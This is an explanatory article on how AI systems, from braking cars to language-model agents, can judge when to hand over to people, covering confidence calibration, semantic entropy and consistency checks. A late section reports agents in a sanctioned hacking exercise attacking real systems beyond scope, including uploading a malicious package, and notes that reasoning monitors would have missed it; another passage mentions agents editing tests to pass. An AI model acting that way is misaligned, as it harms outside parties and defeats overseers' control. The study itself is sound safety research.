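Other people's intentions are hard to predict for a related reason. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second on dry asphalt. In two seconds it could move 30 metres at constant speed or stop after 14. Physics rules out stopping in a much shorter distance, but it doesn't make either choice more likely. Drgoňa and colleagues describe a method in which a network predicts the other driver's steering and acceleration, and the equations of motion turn them into a path. The path is always physically possible, even when the network's prediction is wrong. Conformal prediction can put a region around the path, but the region is reliable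 only while traffic resembles the calibration data.

A port-Hamiltonian model has the same limitation with a pedestrian. A spring has no energy supply of its own, so its past motion reveals a lot about its future. A pedestrian does have one, and can step off the kerb at any moment. Energy is still conserved, but predicting the step requires knowing the input $u$, which conservation of energy does not determine.

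Zheng and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Sinha and colleagues that pairs a quick test for anomalies with a slower language model, which works out how to respond to unfamiliar scenes. The planner uses physics to keep several fallback paths open, which leaves time for the language model to respond, but the judgement about the scene comes from learned knowledge.

### What regulators ask for

UN Regulation No. 157 (2020), on automated lane-keeping, requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must return control to the driver. It sets no permitted rate of missed or false alarms for that task. The driver normally gets at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 150 metres in that time, so a handover request comes too late if the car is already on ice.

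The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles mention an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation for the vehicle as a whole, though manufacturers can justify other measures. Zheng and colleagues observe that research on fallbacks rarely connects its methods to regulators' definitions, and the share of failures a monitor catches is indeed a very different measure from deaths per hour. Suppose a car would have one fatal failure per million hours without a monitor. Catching 63% of these failures in time would reduce the rate to one per 2.7 million hours. To reach one per 10 million through monitoring alone, the car would have to catch 90% of them early enough for the fallback to work.

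## Can language-model agents tell when to hand over?

A language-model agent is a language model that makes plans, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and acts over many steps in situations nobody listed in advance. It might track down an obscure fact or repair a program. At almost every step it faces questions of meaning, like what the police officer's raised hand meant, which could not be answered with physics. The agent can hand over by asking a person, stopping, or leaving a risky action undone.

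Engineers usually read its confidence in one of three ways:

- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for a number, such as the chance from 0 to 100 that the task will succeed.
- **Token probabilities.** The model writes text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. Low probabilities suggest uncertainty.
- **Agreement between samples.** The model answers several times, and the engineer measures how often the answers match. Counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer makes the measure invariant to wording.

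Sampling takes a lot of compute, since ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations. It can also be impossible when an action, such as sending an email, can't be undone so that the agent can try again.

The studies below measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

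### A comparison with a step counter

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks but predicted success 77% of the time. Overconfidence on that scale would rule out using a fixed confidence threshold to decide when to hand over, though the agents' predictions might still be useful for ranking tasks.

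In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had an agent state, at every step, its chance of finishing the task successfully. They compared these estimates with a deliberately crude baseline, which estimated the same chance from the step number alone. In one task, the agent looked up articles to answer 300 questions, with at most six steps for each. In the other, it had up to 50 steps to find and move objects in a simulated household.

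| Model and task | ECE, stated | ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

On the questions, the small advantage in ranking could be due to chance. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered more of the same questions correctly, and its stated confidence was clearly better at ranking than the step number. But its ECE was 0.248, about twice that of the weaker Qwen model.

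The step number predicts failure well on the household tasks because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue until the budget runs out. Llama's stated confidence rose during a run, so its highest values came late, when mostly failing runs were left. That probably explains why its AUROC was below 0.5. But a step counter can't replace a real uncertainty estimate, because it gives every run at step 20 the same score. An agent that handed over based on step number would just have a time limit.

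Recalibration reduced the ECE of Llama's confidence to below 0.001, but only by making the confidence nearly constant at the average success rate. Its AUROC was 0.50, so it was no better than chance at telling successes from failures.

The household simulator can also identify the first step that took an agent further from its goal. That step came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama, and both models' average confidence in it was above 84%. The agents undid the damage in about six runs out of ten, but fewer than one in ten of the runs with such an error succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps the agents had used on the repair.

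### Warnings that come too late

Longer tasks give an agent more time to notice trouble, but *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found only weak signs of failure before the end of a run. The paper tested five open-weight models on three sets of hard research questions, with up to 80 tool calls per run. Stated confidence at the end of a run separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the measures tracked exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70. Combining the measures did not help.

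Suppose an engineer flags every run whose stated confidence is below 80%. Halfway through the run, this would catch 62% of the failures, and 68% of the flagged runs would fail. But about 62% of all runs fail, so flagging runs at random would be nearly as accurate. At the end of the run, the same threshold would catch only 46% of the failures, but 95% of the flagged runs would be failures.

The agents often change direction, which helps to explain the delay. On one of the question sets, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit switch, such as a remark about trying another approach, and the average was 8.5 switches per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search it later abandons is only weakly related to whether its final answer is correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

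For web-search tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish its run and restarting if its confidence is low. In their tests, this gave more correct answers for the same number of steps than pausing to reflect in the middle of a run. Restarting works here because searching the web changes nothing, but an agent that deletes files has to give its warning before it acts.

Agents' estimates of their own success were more reliable when they worked at a command line, where actions change the system. Halfway through these tasks, the estimates had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. The agents also switched direction less often, perhaps because earlier commands limited their later options. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, though the differences were not always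 significant.

### Reliable steps and unreliable tasks

An agent could instead check each action and defer when that action looks risky. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each is right with probability 99%, and a single error ruins the task. If the agent reports 99% every time, its step confidence is perfectly calibrated. The chance that the whole task succeeds still depends on how the errors fall:

- If errors are independent, it is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%.
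- If errors always occur together, one run in 100 goes wrong at every step and the other 99 are flawless, so it is 99%.
- If errors never occur together, each step ruins a different 1% of runs, so it is 50%.

Step confidence is the same in all three cases, but with the earlier losses of 100 for an error and 5 for a handover, the agent should keep the task in the second case and hand it over at the start in the other two.

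The exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities instead:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the chance that step $t$ fails given that every earlier step was right. Even these correct values would not trigger a handover if the agent compared them one at a time with the 5% threshold. When errors never coincide, $\lambda_t$ starts at 1% and reaches only about 2% by step 50, although half the runs fail. The agent has to estimate the risk over the rest of the task.

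Lin and colleagues found that errors tended to cluster in the household runs. For Qwen, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.49, but the observed share of runs with no wrong step was 0.62. Multiplying stated confidence is riskier because it also compounds any miscalibration. In a separate test with chains of four questions, expected calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 on single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains.

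Real agents can also repair some errors, so a wrong step doesn't always ruin the task. This strengthens the case for training confidence estimates directly on the final outcome.

### Training on outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model in the same simulated household. The agent attempted each task six times and stated its confidence $c$ at every step. If $Y$ is 1 for an attempt that succeeded and 0 for one that failed, each step earned a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$. When the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

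$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c = p$, so honest confidence pays best.

Training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward. Much of this came from learning how often the agent fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always reporting 5.7% confidence would have given an ECE of zero and a mean squared error of 0.054. The trained agents had mean squared errors of 0.044 to 0.054, so even the best was only modestly better than this constant report.

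The agents learned to predict somewhat better which tasks they would fail. Among the most confident tenth of early steps, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, while 20% of all attempts succeeded. That could help a dispatcher decide which tasks to give the agent, but it would not meet the 5% threshold, because at least a third of those steps came from failed attempts.

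Telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task was harder. The AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. In a second environment, a text adventure, the AUROC for the first three steps improved after training, but the gain faded over the full run. An agent like this could more easily decline a task at the outset than notice that its current attempt was going wrong.

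### What post-training does to confidence

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, often with rewards based on human ratings or correct answers. Several researchers argue that post-training damages the base model's calibration.

Scoring is one reason models guess instead of admitting they don't know. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 more on average. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would score better on average only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, make the same criticism of right-or-wrong rewards in training.

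*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut) describes a test of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability a model gave its chosen answer was well calibrated in base models but poorly calibrated in chat models, and more capable chat models were no better calibrated. In both kinds, however, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Post-training had therefore harmed calibration but preserved some information about which answers were correct. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version.

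If the ranking still holds, an engineer can use labelled cases to correct the probabilities, but that correction may be wrong after a shift, as it was for satellite images under cloud. The evidence also comes mostly from single questions. Hathidara's agents became better calibrated through further training, so the problem seems to be what developers reward rather than post-training itself.

### Tests with a real shift

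The experiments by Lin, Li and Hathidara did not compare familiar conditions with shifted ones, and Hathidara retrained the agent for each environment. Their results therefore show how hard the handover decision is without distribution shift.

In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a shift in the agent itself. They fitted confidence estimators to runs of a base model that answers questions by searching, then applied them after reinforcement learning had changed how the model works. Four of six estimators lost between 12% and 34% of their AUROC. The worst fell from 0.745 to 0.491, no better than guessing. Part of the loss remained even when the tool results and final answers were the same before and after training, so changes in the reasoning alone could mislead the estimators.

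Agreement between samples held up much better. Ren and colleagues kept each run fixed up to its final answer, then sampled five short answers. Agreement among these answers had an AUROC of around 0.7 to 0.8 both before and after the training. This is encouraging for a measure that needs little compute and no labels, but it is again available only at the end of a run.

Distribution shift can also come from a new agent. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, trained a predictor on the runs of some coding agents and used it to stop an unfamiliar agent's runs once success or failure seemed at least 95% certain. The predictor did not break down generally across the ten models. It made persistent errors on only two, overstating success by about 14 percentage points for one and failure by about 11 for the other. Neither error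 was confirmed on a second benchmark. An average over all ten agents would have hidden both errors, so a buyer would need to check the results for the particular agent.

Calibration methods have had mixed results when the subject matter changes. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fitted a simple model to features of whole runs. On an unfamiliar benchmark of general assistant tasks, it had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared. But the same method was among the four that got worse in Ren and colleagues' test. For single questions, *CALIBER* (2026) reports that confidence training on mathematics improved calibration on other subjects, though sizeable errors remained.

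All these tests used tasks with answers that someone could mark as right or wrong. None placed an agent in a situation where the goal itself had become unclear.

### Asking for help

Plaut argues that agents will inevitably face situations where their training doesn't determine the right action. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on a counter that is always empty, and one day there is a vase in the way. Its training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or irrelevant, so the robot can't work out which is true, however well it generalises. Training can't cover every possible object, and people can't watch every action a machine takes. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help, or take a safe action until help arrives.

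Plaut's team tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. The agent was an ordinary game-playing network, not a language model. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. Under the distribution shift, the coin was elsewhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let the agent call on an expert, who took over for the rest of the level.

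Standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, including an ensemble, did no better than deciding at random at the start of a level whether to ask for help. Two simple rules did best. Under the first, the agent asked for help when its preferred action had a low probability. Under the second, it asked with a fixed probability at every time step. Like the step counter in the household, the second rule works because failing runs last longer, which makes them more likely to lead to a request. As Plaut acknowledges, it also relies on the wrong goal being harmless. If touching the wall had been fatal, most requests would have come too late.

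For language-model agents, the team tested a simpler form of caution by stating in the prompt that the agent could quit. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools, and another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Only telling agents they could quit raised average safety by 0.17. Also listing when they must quit, such as when they couldn't rule out harm, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Plaut notes that the experiment lacked a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement. The experiment also didn't compare familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones.

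### The cost of help, and its absence

Requests for help take people's time. If an agent takes 100 steps an hour and asks for help at 5% of them, a supervisor who needs three minutes per request can supervise only four agents. Plaut replies that nobody should deploy high-stakes agents without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to deploy them without it. Current models may instead ask too rarely. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification.

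Whether a request for help is worthwhile depends on the consequences of failure as well as its likelihood. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which isn't. They recommend comparing the expected result of intervening now with that of continuing, so two runs with the same 20% risk can call for different decisions.

An agent that hides its uncertainty is a harder problem. Plaut accepts that an agent with bad aims might avoid asking for help, and does not offer the approach as a way to catch such an agent after deployment. Plaut hopes to train agents to be uncertain about their objective, which would give them a reason to ask.

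Help may also be slow or unavailable. Plaut's theoretical work covers agents with and without a mentor. An agent with a mentor can use a learning method whose average performance approaches the mentor's while the share of steps that need help falls towards zero, even if some mistakes are permanent. For example, if requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would make 100 in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in the first million. Without a mentor, the agent needs a fallback that is always safe. Doing nothing may be safe before an agent starts moving a company's database, but not after it has moved half of it.

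The guarantee with a mentor also requires that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one carries over to similar ones. Pixel differences would be a poor measure of similarity in CoinRun, because moving the coin alters only a few pixels but changes where the agent should go, while a new background would alter most of the pixels without affecting what the agent should do.

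## Do open-ended agents have anything like a conservation law?

The agent in CoinRun has no law to show which differences between situations matter, but a braking car does. The braking formula is useful for deferral because it passes three tests:

- It holds outside the training data, on ice as well as on asphalt.
- A machine can check its predictions against measurements, for example from an accelerometer.
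- It rules out many wrong answers, because only the friction coefficient is unknown.

Language-model agents work mostly with text and software, where nobody has found an equation like this. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, which do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

### Answers that mean the same thing

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning shouldn't affect how much anyone trusts it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this invariance into a measure of uncertainty. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

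1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, compute the semantic entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" gives the example of a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a protein variant called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes names G12D instead. Suppose the model gives ten differently worded answers, seven with G12C and three with G12D. The semantic entropy is 0.61. An entropy that treated every wording as a separate answer would be 2.30, whichever variants the answers named. Semantic entropy would be zero if all ten answers named the same variant, even if that variant were G12D.

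Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations also scored 0.69, and did worse on questions that differed from its training data. Semantic entropy doesn't rely on labelled examples that a shift could make out of date.

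Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that the method captures the randomness in how a model generates an answer but not the model's lack of knowledge.

Consistent mistakes are common. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested four newer models on seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions that led to false answers produced only one group of answers, and therefore an entropy of zero. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62. A measure based on token probabilities did better on all seven datasets, scoring 0.56 to 0.81.

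The grouping may cause part of the problem. On summaries of financial texts, a measure that used degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.75, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. Software that compares whole texts can rate two summaries as almost identical even when their figures differ.

Long outputs cause another problem, because each new sentence builds on the earlier ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a series with the false claims that directly followed it. The later claims were almost four times as numerous, and their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. Once a model has written that a scientist worked in Vienna, repeated samples may agree on the name of a Viennese institute, although the scientist never lived there. An agent's plan could go wrong in the same way.

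For agents, actions matter more than wording. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each task ten times, found points where different runs had reached the same situation, and measured how often the agent then took the same action. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five by going to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 possible pairs of runs agreed, a score of 0.44.

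Averaged over three models and three simulated environments, this measure predicted success with an AUROC of 0.81. Stated confidence scored 0.77, and entropy over complete sequences of actions scored 0.63. The results were weakest for online shopping, where failed runs often followed the same steps as successful ones: search, click on a product, choose the options and buy. The agent also acted very consistently on some tasks that it never completed. Like other sampling methods, this one works only where the agent can try again.

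Even whether two actions count as the same depends on the setting. In the household environment, "go to" means little without the destination. But in an environment with hundreds of software functions, Ma and colleagues got slightly better results by comparing only the functions' names.

A model should give the same answer however a question is worded. This requirement also applies to unfamiliar questions, and software can check it without knowing the right answer. But it rules out very little, because any answer passes if the model gives it for every wording. The requirement relates only rewordings of the same question, just as a crystal's rotational symmetry relates only rotated copies of the same crystal.

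### Probabilities that add up

The laws of probability also apply to every subject. If an agent gives a 2% chance that a command will delete a customer's files, it should give a 98% chance that it won't. If it gives 70% instead, the two numbers add up to 72%, so at least one of them must be off by 14 points or more. This mismatch is a good reason to hand over, and it can be detected without running the command.

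*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied such checks to forecasts by two language models. The table shows how often each model violated a rule strongly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 31% | 13% |
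| Records and running totals move in only one direction | 42% | 16% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

The stronger model did much better on the simple rules but only a little better on Bayes' rule, which requires $P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A)$.

A year later, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to ten rules. It counted a violation if it was at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule about opposites in 58% of cases. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports more favourable results, with most models already handling mutually exclusive and nested events reliably.

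The result depends on the questions and the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about a stock's return the next day. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either of the two, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. If these were prices, someone could buy the first two bets and sell the third to make a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever the stock does.

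The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least coherent. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise this profit tenfold.

More coherent models tended to be more accurate. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, the rank correlation between incoherence and forecasting error was 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities, but the correlation for the rule about opposites was −0.36 on questions from news articles. Part of the relationship probably exists because better models are both more coherent and more accurate.

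A coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks. An agent that puts the risk for the deleted files at 2% and the chance of the opposite at 98% passes too, even if the true risk is 20%.

Correcting an incoherent forecast guarantees only a small improvement. Suppose a model gives 70% to an event and 50% to its opposite. Subtracting 10 points from each makes them add up to 100%. The total squared error then falls by 0.02 either way, from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't, so most of the error remains. If the event happens, the forecast for the event itself is worse than before the correction.

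*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of correcting forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with web search. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
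| Use a language model with no training for the task | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Use a model trained to reconcile forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

Averaging ten forecasts improved accuracy more than making them perfectly coherent did. The trained model did best, but its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7% without access to the forecaster's reasoning, so most of the benefit came from the evidence in that reasoning.

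Improving accuracy may help coherence more than improving coherence helps accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training on the outcomes of forecasts made the forecasts more coherent, although the training didn't reward coherence. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to obey particular coherence rules, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or more coherent on other rules.

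### Rules that software enforces

Digital systems have their own laws. A function accepts only certain types of input, a ledger has to balance, and a program has to pass its tests. Permissions are stronger than most laws in that software can enforce them. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete a record, no matter how unfamiliar its task is.

However, basic rules about form exclude few mistakes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested eight fairly small models on requests that required calling software functions. On the combined set of solvable requests, only 3.4% of the outputs failed to parse as valid code. A syntax check would have caught those outputs, but it would miss a valid call with the wrong recipient.

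The structure still helped measure uncertainty. Ye and colleagues improved semantic entropy by grouping calls by their parsed structure, so that superficial differences in the code didn't count as disagreement. But the entropy methods had no clear advantage over the probability of a single call, which had an average AUROC of 0.76.

A fixed list of actions also makes uncertainty easier to define. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) measures the entropy over an agent's 17 permitted actions, so differences in wording don't count as uncertainty. But it warns that a concentrated distribution doesn't show that the agent is behaving correctly.

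An agent that can pay any of 500 approved suppliers any whole-number amount from 1 to 10,000 has five million valid payments to choose from. Requiring the books to balance excludes none of them, because every payment subtracts from one account what it adds to another. Requiring each payment to match one of 40 open invoices leaves only 40. The invoice rule is much more useful, but it is specific to one company's way of working and will block a legitimate refund that has no invoice.

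Software tests resemble the collocation points of a physics-informed network. They check a program at selected inputs, and the program can be wrong everywhere else. An agent that can edit the tests can also make them pass without fixing the program.

Permissions can also help by limiting the loss $L$, even if the agent's estimate of its chance of error doesn't improve. If handing over counts as a loss of 5, reducing the worst loss from 100 to 20 raises the risk above which the agent should hand over from 5% to 25%. An agent that reports a 2% risk when the true risk is 20% is then right to act. If the agent works on a copy of the database, a person can review all the changes at once before they take effect, but this doesn't work for an email.

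A model may not learn a domain's exact laws, even when the domain is narrow. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, on positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the position's value. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A difference of more than 0.5 proves that at least one evaluation is badly wrong, so checking for such differences would be a good way to detect errors, although agreement wouldn't prove that an evaluation is right.

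### A prior over explanations of the world

An AI system could keep a list of possible explanations of its situation, with a probability for each, instead of looking for ready-made laws. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes a proposal of this kind by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Their Scientist AI would explain data and answer questions about what is probably true, rather than act as an agent. Another system could use those answers to decide whether an action is too risky.

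The proposal replaces ordinary reinforcement learning, which tends to settle on the highest-scoring explanation, with a method that samples explanations in proportion to their scores. If two explanations score 60 and 40, the system would sample the second one 40% of the time. An agent consulting the system would therefore still receive a warning if the second explanation implied that the agent's plan was dangerous.

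Guaranteed safe AI, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, combines a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that tries to prove that the AI meets the specification according to the model. If the verifier can't find a proof, the system can hand over control. UK AISI describes a related approach, Safeguarded AI, which aims for quantitative guarantees in a particular context of use.

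Both proposals need a language for writing the explanations, and UK AISI lists the choice of language for Scientist AI's prior as an open problem. The choice matters because a common kind of prior favours short explanations, halving the probability for each extra bit of length. Suppose an agent has cleared many temporary folders that contained no customer files. The explanations "temporary files are disposable" and "temporary files are disposable unless a customer put them there" fit this experience equally well.

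If the second explanation is five bits longer, it has a probability of 1 in 33, or about 3%. That is below the earlier 5% threshold, so the agent deletes a customer's files the first time it finds them in such a folder. In a language that has a short word for customers' files, the difference might be only two bits. The probability would then be 1 in 5, and the agent would ask first. The data are the same in both cases, so the choice of language determines the probability, as the engineer's chosen figure did for the mirror-image road sign.

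The most serious objection is that the true explanation may not be among those the system considers. More data would then make the system confident in the best wrong explanation, and a proof based on a wrong model of the world guarantees nothing about the real world. A defender can reply that the system should reserve some probability for "none of these" and act only if the action is safe under every explanation that still fits. That would prevent some disasters, but it could also cause constant handovers, and someone would still have to choose how much probability to reserve.

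Critics also doubt that anyone can define harm mathematically for open-ended tasks. In response, UK AISI proposes formalising arguments gradually, for example by numbering claims and defining key terms, which would make mistakes easier to find long before a full proof is possible. UK AISI also notes that nobody knows how to check efficiently whether the proposed sampling method has learned the right probabilities. Researchers can check it on problems small enough to solve exactly, but that doesn't guarantee it will work on larger ones.

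### A false assumption about the setting

In 2026, several language-model agents acted on a false assumption. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked them, as an exercise, to break into a fictional company's computers. The prompts stated that the agents had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In its September assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic found that the agents had attacked real systems and tended to dismiss evidence that those systems were real.

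The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where fifteen outside systems installed it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its steps.

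This resembles a misspecified prior, but an ordinary strong prior doesn't fully explain it. Suppose a Bayesian system starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that the internet is real, and each output is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent outputs, the probability that the internet is real is about 98%, and Claude Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions.

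A Bayesian system would keep its belief in a simulation only if it had ruled out the alternative completely or if its idea of a simulation could explain any observation. Another model in the incidents came close to the second case when it concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. A perfect replica would produce the same outputs as the real internet, so no output could count against the model's conclusion. An unlimited error term in a river's water balance has the same fault, since it can account for any measurement.

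The comparison does not hold for actions. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, these signs led it to acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as before. A wrong prior can't explain this, because changing the stated belief should then have changed the decision.

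In one follow-up exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. If we assign a loss of 1,000 to attacking a real company and a loss of 5 to stopping, the model should stop whenever the probability exceeds 0.5%. Both 5% and 1–2% are above that threshold, so better calibration alone would not have prevented the attack.

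Direct statements had more effect. When a line of output stated unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A Bayesian system would not lose information just because it had taken a few more steps.

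Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so it was wrong about what it had permission to do.

A monitor that relies on an agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistake. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to the same false assumption, that the environment was simulated.

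"There is no internet access" would have been a useful law if software had enforced it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. An automatic test could also have checked the assumption before each run by trying to reach an outside address. The test would have had to run from every machine the agent could reach, because one model reached the internet by routing its traffic through the computers it was supposed to attack.

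### Is there enough structure?

Narrow digital domains are the most promising, because several rules can constrain the same action. A payment that has to match an approved supplier, an open invoice and a delivery record can be wrong in only a few ways. Learned models of the world might extend this to broader tasks. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would struggle to pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent model of the world, so a large and changing set of checks might reveal more than any single rule.

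The evidence for that hope is mixed. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations from rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so the model did not become more consistent in general.

Sceptics can point to Plaut's coffee-making robot, since no law of logic determines whether it may break the vase. Universal rules, such as the laws of probability, permit almost any action. Rules that exclude most actions, such as the invoice rule, apply only where someone has set them up, so they often won't cover an agent that plans a conference or answers a company's letters.

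Physics also has weak laws that leave most details open. Conservation of heat leaves 99 of 100 temperatures in a rod undetermined, much as balanced books leave all five million payments possible. In that sense, agents already have something like conservation laws. But they lack an equivalent of the braking formula, which describes an unfamiliar road with one number that a car can measure. In many open-ended tasks, the most important unknown is what the user wants, and often the only reliable way to find out is to ask them.
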